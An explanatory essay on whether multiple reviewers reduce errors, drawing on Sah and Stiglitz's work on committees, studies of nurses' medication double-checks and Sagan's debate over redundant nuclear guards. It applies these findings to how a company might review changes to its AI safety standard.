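*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how organisations make decisions when the people judging projects sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. If a project needs everyone's approval in turn, the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. If any one person can approve it, the reverse happens.

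Suppose three reviewers at the invented company each approve 20 per cent of harmful changes by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three would approve the same harmful change only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that in one case in ten the reviewers face a shared pressure strong enough to make them all approve, such as pressure from a chief executive who can dismiss them and wants the model released this week. The share of harmful changes that get through rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 per cent. A fourth reviewer would reduce this only to 10.1 per cent, and even a hundred reviewers couldn't get it below 10 per cent. Keeping the same three reviewers but halving how often the pressure occurs would reduce it to 5.8 per cent.

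Extra keys also block sound changes. If each reviewer approves a sound change 90 per cent of the time, all three do so only 73 per cent of the time. A rule that any two of the three must approve is much kinder to sound changes, but it lets more harmful ones through:

| Who must approve | Harmful changes that pass, no shared pressure | Harmful changes that pass, shared pressure in one case in ten | Sound changes that pass, no shared pressure |
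|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 28% | 90% |
| Both of two | 4% | 13.6% | 81% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 10.7% | 72.9% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 19.4% | 97.2% |

Without shared pressure, requiring two of three reviewers to approve a change lets through fewer harmful changes and blocks fewer sound ones than relying on a single reviewer. Choosing between two of three and all three is harder. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how much agreement a committee should require, given the two kinds of error and the cost of extra evaluation. If 10 of 100 proposals are harmful and there is no shared pressure, requiring all three approvals instead of two stops about one more harmful change and blocks about 22 more sound ones. That could be worthwhile for a rule about biological weapons but not for a rule about the format of reports.

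All these figures assume that a reviewer works as hard with two colleagues as alone. If the three reviewers were less careful and each missed 60 per cent of harmful changes, together they would miss 21.6 per cent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would.

### Telling the second nurse the answer

Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 millilitres of a drug for a child, and a nurse misreads this as 5. In an independent check, a second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe holds 5 millilitres, and the colleague agrees because it does.

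Hospitals often ask for independent checks without explaining them. For *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (2026), Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63 per cent required the check to be independent, but only 26 per cent gave further detail on how to do a check or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer described nurses asking a colleague "can you check this morphine?" when the safer question was "what is this?"

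Nurses may prime each other even where the policy is clear. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) reports that her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The hospital's policy set out the independent check step by step and required one for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of these, or 1 per cent, though an audit of signatures would have shown excellent compliance. For another 92.5 per cent they did a primed check, and for the rest an incomplete check or none.

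### What the second check caught

The Australian team compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. Where the policy required a second check, they found 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete check and 71 without one. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, they found no significant association between checking and errors.

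This is good evidence that primed checks, as nurses ordinarily did them, added little. It can't show whether independent checks work, because there were too few to analyse. The study also didn't assign checks at random, and being watched may have made the nurses more careful.

When the policy left the decision to the nurses, doses that got a second check did have fewer errors (29 per 100) than doses that didn't (37 per 100). Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks. They may have asked when they were unsure, which gave the second nurse a real question to answer. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

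Earlier studies had disagreed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies published up to October 2018 and rated only three as good. One of the three, which followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found significantly fewer errors with double-checking. Another found no significant association between double-checking and errors, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

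Some of the weaker studies had serious flaws. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched patients' records for errors in the other group. People miss or conceal some of their own mistakes, so this probably made double-checking look better than it was. An Australian trial from 1992 covered 129,234 doses and found 2.12 errors per thousand with two nurses and 2.98 with one. But it relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on every ward during the trial, whichever system it used.

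The good study that found no significant association was a simulation. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that needed a double check or one that didn't. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug:

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
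|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

These differences are large but very uncertain, because there were so few pairs. For the wrong dose, the data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of detection with double-checking to odds almost 28 times higher. The two groups also handled different drugs. The double-checking group gave insulin, which nurses may treat more cautiously than the sedative the other group gave, whatever the checking policy.

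Koyama and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that recommends selective double-checking, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argued that hospitals should keep using the checks with care. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because ISMP recommends independent checks and most of the studies didn't record whether the checks were independent. Douglass and colleagues did record this, and found that independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed checks did.

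### Testing truly independent checks

Westbrook's team has since tested independent checking directly. In a simulation published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked both alone and in pairs that had to check independently. The researchers randomised the order and planted errors among the medicines. Nurses working alone found 66 per cent of the errors, and pairs found 78 per cent.

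A single nurse missed about 34 per cent of the errors, while pairs missed 22 per cent. If two nurses' mistakes were unrelated, pairs should have missed about 11 per cent (0.34 × 0.34). Adding a second nurse therefore helped, but it removed only about a third of the misses instead of the expected two-thirds.

One explanation is that some errors are hard for anyone to see. Another is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when somebody else shares the task. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This appears to describe each nurse's performance, since the pairs together found more. Loafing was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, who found 73 per cent of errors alone and 67 per cent in pairs, though that difference was not statistically significant. Experienced nurses improved from 63 per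 cent alone to 82 per cent in pairs.

Giving the second person a specific task may help more than telling them to be careful. In a 2010 simulation, listed in a table published by the US patient safety organisation ECRI, a second nurse tried to spot medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses found 15 per cent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. But checking the right step doesn't always catch the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that a double check could have intercepted reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of those cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

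Second checks also take time. In the Australian observational study, each took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that removed mandatory checks for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to try a similar change in six hospital services in England.

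The case for dropping double-checks is strong for routine medicines but much weaker for changes to an AI safety standard. Koyama and colleagues point out that double-checking may be most valuable for preventing rare catastrophes, which studies of this size can hardly detect. A company revises its framework a few times a year, so a second review adds little work, and its reviewers are less likely to check mechanically than nurses who check medicines all day. But reviewers of a safety rule often have no correct answer to look up, as a nurse does when comparing a syringe with a prescription. The head of product also wants them to approve the change, whereas the first nurse wants the second to catch any mistake.

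### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US nuclear sites rushed to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

- An extra component can bring a failure that defeats the whole system. Institutional Investor repeats two of his examples: an aircraft with two more engines also has two more that could explode, and an additional guard might be an infiltrator.
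- Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work.
- People who feel better protected may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

In a published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance but showed how much Sagan's figures depended on his assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard alone is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 per cent effective, five are 56 per cent effective, and six are completely ineffective. If each additional guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the group's effectiveness reaches about 92 per cent at five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5 per cent reduction, it gets close to 100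 per cent.

No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn thought the second kind more plausible, because experienced operators employ large guard forces, and he suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks. He added that more guards might help because guards who expect to lose may run away, and because one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. Apostolakis (2004) went further in *Redundancy and nuclear security* and thought that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common failures and shirking, but it can't show how strong they are at a real plant.

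The infiltrator is less of a problem for approvals. An extra guard has a gun and access to the site, but an extra reviewer whose approval is required can only refuse. A corrupt reviewer therefore can't push a change through alone, though they could still leak confidential details of the company's security. Shirking and overcompensation apply more directly. Reviewers can leave the close reading to one another, and the head of product may propose bolder changes because "three people will look at it anyway".

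### Getting three judgements from three reviewers

The hospital studies suggest that a company should have its reviewers write down their judgements separately before they talk. In the case of the stolen weights, each reviewer would list the past test results that the new wording would change. A reviewer who finds the contractor's laptop would have to write it down before hearing that everyone else considers the edit a clarification.

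Reviewers should still meet afterwards. In a trial with 1,680 patients, adverse events in emergency departments fell by 40 per cent when doctors systematically cross-checked one another's work, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet. The fall was mainly in near misses (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018, *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*), but it suggests that colleagues can help each other with complicated cases. If a reviewer changes their mind at the meeting, the company should keep the first answer and the reason for the change.

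Separate answers add little if all three reviewers rely on the head of product's summary. If the summary leaves out the laptop, even careful reviewers can make the same mistake. One reviewer could start from the hackers' own report, another from interviews with the security staff, and the third from earlier versions of the rule and the reasons for them. Each would still have to judge the whole change, because if the company gave each reviewer a different third of the text, only one person would check each sentence.

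The company also needs a record of refusals, because a proposer can keep trying. Suppose the head of product rewords a harmful change ten times, and the reviewers judge each version afresh, under no shared pressure and with the same error rates as before. The chance that at least one version passes is about 8 per cent if all three reviewers must approve and about 67 per cent if only two must. Reviewers who can see the nine earlier refusals and the reasons for them are much less likely to treat the tenth version as a new idea.

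The same record can help identify a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who rejects one sound change in ten would have only a 4 per cent chance of approving thirty sound changes in a row, so thirty straight approvals would be reason to check the reviewer's work more closely. Most companies will have fewer revisions than that, but they could borrow a method from the hospital simulations and occasionally submit a proposal with a known flaw.
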